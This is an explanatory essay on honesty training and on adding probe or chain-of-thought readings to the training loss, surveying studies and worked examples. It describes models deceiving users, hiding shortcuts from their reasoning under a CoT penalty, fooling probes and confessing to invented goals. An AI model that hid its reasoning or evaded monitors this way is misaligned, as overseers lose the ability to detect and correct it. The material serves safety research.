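Training could make a model's reports more honest by making it more truthful in general or by teaching it to answer a particular kind of question well. The Anthropic results and the transfer from trivia to secret objectives both suggest a broader change. Yet after Li and colleagues' training, GPT-4.1 completed its hidden objectives about as often as before. It still deceived users throughout a task and told the truth only when asked. Its objectives were also written in its prompt, whereas a model that had acquired an objective during training might be unable to describe it, however honest it was.

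Some methods are designed to change only the model's report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona in a set of add-on weights that are switched off while the model gives its ordinary answers. This training therefore can't make those answers worse or more honest.

A model's honesty score can rise without any change to its weights. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, added a direction for honesty to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it was running. Its MASK score rose from 20.8% to 38.0%, a larger gain than fine-tuning it towards the same goal produced. So a fairly small intervention can make a model report more of what it already represents, and training that produces a similar gain might be doing no more than this.

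More confessions can also mean more invented ones. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models to imitate teachers with 14 implanted bad habits, then asked the students about their behaviour. Confession rates varied greatly with the habit and the wording of the question. One control student, whose teacher had no such habit, also confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals that it had largely made up to suit the question. Without such a control, researchers who count confessions could mistake suggestibility for honesty.

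A better test of disposition would give a model a reason to hide something, confirm that the model represents the truth, and measure whether it discloses the information without being asked about the misbehaviour. Barak and colleagues make the related point that confessions may be honest about the questions developers ask but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

Current models may also lack the disposition that honesty training would need to change. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training medium-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. In most cases, this had nearly the same effect on later behaviour as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models knew made them only slightly more dishonest about unrelated things. The essay suggests that a model may develop a general habit of deception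 only if it has successfully concealed private information over a long period. None of the honesty experiments trained a model with that kind of history, so they provide little evidence of how such a model would respond.

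## What happens when an internal property is written into the loss?

Most honesty training scores what a model writes, including its confessions. Developers can also compute a number from the model's activations and add it to the loss, so that training does measure an internal property:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{internal}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss. $L_{\text{internal}}$ might be a probe's estimate of the probability that the model is lying, or the distance between some activations and their target values. The number $\lambda$ sets how much task performance can be traded for improvement in the internal term.

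The second term contains a probe's reading of the property, so training can lower it in two ways. It can change the property, or it can change the activations that the probe uses while the property stays the same. In the second case, the reading no longer tracks the property.

### A penalty that training can avoid

Suppose two hidden units both make a model's text more toxic, with strengths $a$ and $b$, so that the text's toxicity is $a + b$. The training text has a toxicity of 2, which gives a task loss of $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$. The model starts at $a = b = 1$ and fits the training text perfectly, but the developer wants the model's text to be less toxic.

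If a probe measures the sum, the developer can add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a+b)^2$. Training then ends with a toxicity of $2/(1+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 halves the toxicity and raises the task loss from 0 to 0.5, while setting it to 0.1 lowers the toxicity only to 1.82.

If the probe instead measures only the first unit, the penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}a^2$. For any positive $\lambda$, training then ends at $a = 0$ and $b = 2$. The probe's reading and the task loss are both zero, but the toxicity is still 2. With $\lambda = 1$ and steps of size 0.1, the toxicity falls to about 1.71 after eight steps, then climbs back as $b$ grows. A new probe fitted to both units would detect the toxicity again, much as a new classifier found the letter *c* in the networks that Ravichander and colleagues had trained to hide it.

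Training restored the toxicity because the task loss depended on it. If the toxicity were a by-product with no effect on the task loss, the same penalty would take $a$ to 0 and leave $b$ at 1, halving the toxicity. Even a poor probe can therefore help reduce a property that doesn't affect the task loss.

### Using probes as a reward

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce false statements by Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check Gemma's factual claims with web searches, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

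When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it in a separate context. Other probes scored the retraction or correction. The reward for reinforcement learning was this score multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

The probes stayed fixed throughout training and ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma that processed the trained model's text. The reward therefore depended only on the trained model's outputs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model couldn't raise it by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy.

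The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 percentage points of this came from changes in the trained model's ordinary answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. For each flagged claim, the system also wrote 32 candidate responses and used the probes to choose among them. Inserting corrections into the original model's answers, without any reinforcement learning, reduced false claims by about 30%, so training accounts for much less than the full 58%.

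The model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. The reward probes also selected good corrections about equally well whether they ran on the frozen copy or on the trained model. This was not guaranteed, and Prasad and colleagues say further training might change it.

The method is much cheaper than using Gemini with web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about \$3,800, compared with an estimated \$344,000 for Gemini. But the probes learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, so they can repeat its systematic mistakes. They also reward accuracy rather than honesty.

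### Reducing toxicity through a probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested two ways of using a probe on a Gemma model with one billion weights. The first added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss during supervised fine-tuning on toxic internet comments. The gradient passed through the probe into the model's activations, so training could change those activations directly, as in the example with two units.

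The second method was preference training. The original model generated five responses to each prompt, and the probe identified the least and most toxic. Training then made the least toxic response more probable relative to the most toxic one. The probe only labelled the data, so no gradient passed through it. For comparison, another set of labels came from a classifier that used only the text.

All the probes stayed fixed during training. Afterwards, the researchers fitted new probes to the trained models to check whether toxicity was still readable. In the table, a probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random toxic response above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

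| Training | Toxic responses | Score of training probes | Score of refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic. Preference training reduced this share, while supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments increased it. The penalty offset only a little of the increase, as one would expect when a penalty opposes the task loss. Raising the penalty's weight $\lambda$ did not reliably help. With the best way of combining ten probes, the toxic share was 37% at $\lambda = 1$, 36% at 10, 32% at 100 and 34% at 1,000.

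Toxicity remained easy to detect after both kinds of probe-based training. With supervised fine-tuning, the single probe used in training detected it slightly less well than without a penalty, but refitted probes recovered the difference. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training mostly lowered the probe's estimates for all responses without changing their order. If so, a developer who kept the old alarm threshold would miss some toxic responses, even though the probe could still rank responses by toxicity.

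The lowest score came from a model whose training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on the probe's labels encourages the model to keep the features the probe relies on, whereas training on the text classifier's labels does not. Their explanation is a plausible guess based on one run per method. The toxicity rates came from only 100 test prompts, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three responses.

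Neither this study nor the Goodfire one refitted the probes *during* training. Refitting would block some of the ways a model can lower the penalty while keeping the property. In the two-unit example, a new probe would pick up the second unit, so the penalty would apply to it too. But repeated refitting also pushes the model to make the property unreadable by any probe of that type. If the property survived in a more complicated form, fitting another linear probe at the end would no longer reveal it.

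### Assigning concepts to chosen dimensions

Developers can avoid searching for a feature by deciding in advance where the model should put it. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) did this with Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3,072 activations per token at each layer. They reserved 16 of these activations as flags for five concepts: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming.

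Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers wrote the correct flag values into the activations at every layer, so the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped doing this and added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_t\, L_{\text{position}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, and $L_{\text{position}}$ is the average squared difference between the flags and their correct values. The weight $\lambda_t$ grew during training, so the model gradually had to produce the flags itself.

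The model could have set the flags without using them, since its 3,056 other activations could represent the same concepts. To test this, Ye and Cui overwrote the flags while the model was answering a request for a funny story. With the animal and dog flags on, it wrote about a dog. With the animal flag on and the dog flag off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel.

The researchers used probes only to examine the result, not as part of the loss, so training did not reward fooling them. Before training, probes on all the activations detected the five concepts with an average accuracy of 82.3%. After training, probes without access to the flags had an accuracy of 71.9%. For finance, a concept with no flag, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. Training had therefore moved some of the information about the five concepts into the flags, though a good deal remained elsewhere.

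Ye and Cui attribute this to efficiency, because a second copy of a concept takes up space that the model could use for something else. They found some evidence that space is scarce. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved activations and to 12.22 with 128. But the first stage of training probably matters too, because it supplied correct flags that helped predict the text, so the next-token loss directly favoured using them. Training without that stage would show how much efficiency can do alone.

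The method also depends on correct labels. Ye and Cui had them because they chose the concepts for each synthetic text in advance. An honesty flag would need labels for whether the model believed what it was saying. If people could supply these only for cases they understood, the flag might track what people would recognise as a lie. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the diamond in the vault.

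### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. The CoT is text, not an activation, but developers use both as evidence of how the model reached its answer. They generally try to keep the CoT out of the reward.

In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had failed to keep a penalty for taking shortcuts from reaching the reasoning in a small earlier training run, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company examined the run, which was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the safety work on that model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) accompanied its release.

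Over the run, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

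In a comparable run where Google calculated the penalty without the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run, though the comparison is between only two small runs.

A little accidental pressure on a model's reasoning may do less damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes the same mistake of grading the chain of thought in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it kept its policy of not grading reasoning.

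Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees with this analysis but describes an effect it could have missed. The affected graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training responses. If the model's reasoning mentioned a goal such as gaining power in one in a thousand of those responses, and the graders marked down only the ones that mentioned it, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. A general measure of how well its reasoning can be monitored would hardly change. The reviewers consider this unlikely, but it would remove the kind of evidence that developers would most regret losing.

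### Should developers keep some readings out of the loss?

The argument for keeping internal properties out of the loss is that a check is informative only if a bad model is likely to fail it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on its method or the technique they use to inspect that method, because otherwise they teach the model to defeat the inspection, as Long recounts in *can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique*.

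Training against a deception detector can make deception less likely but also make the detector worse at catching it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to 2.6%. Now suppose the developers had trained against the detector, which reduced the initial chance of deception to 5% but left the detector catching only 20% of deceptive models. The chance of deception after a pass would then be 4.2%, so it would have been better to save the detector for testing. If training had instead cut the initial chance to 2%, with the detector equally weakened, the chance after a pass would be 1.7%, and training would have been the better choice.

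The disagreement is therefore about how much training on a reading improves the property, and how much it makes the reading less reliable. Neither is well known for deception. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that penalising a deception detector's reading can make a model honest, but can also teach it to hide its deception from the detector.

Saving a reading for testing doesn't fully protect it either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that when researchers penalised a model for mentioning a kind of cheating in its output, the model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The same weights produce both, so training on the output can also change the reasoning. Redwood Research thinks this spillover could plausibly matter more than the small amounts of accidental grading at OpenAI. It also points out, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating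 inadequate processes*, that a policy of keeping readings out of training depends on how well it is carried out. Anthropic had exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The best argument for including internal readings in the loss is that outputs sometimes provide no signal to train on. When an honest model and a deceptive one have the same task loss, even a small weight $\lambda$ on the internal reading would favour whichever model has the better reading. A detector used only for testing can reject the deceptive model, but it provides no gradient towards the honest one.

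Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that training on a model's internals can work if it doesn't oppose the task loss. Its example is a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang. Removing the gradient's component along known pirate features eventually fails, because producing pirate slang still lowers the loss and the model learns another way to do it. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, by contrast, removing a gradient component did stop the unwanted learning, because the student's task didn't depend on that learning. A developer who wants to penalise an internal property should therefore first find out whether lowering the task loss depends on it.

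Goodfire also proposes a compromise: training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs fast tools that use little compute, since they may run millions of times, while a test before release can use slower tools that need more compute. Goodfire acknowledges that this is untested on the most capable models and that many current tools share assumptions about how networks represent features. In the two-unit example, a second tool would expose the evasion only if it also measured $b$. If both tools relied on $a$, both would miss the evasion, and their agreement would make the developer more confident in a model that was as toxic as before.
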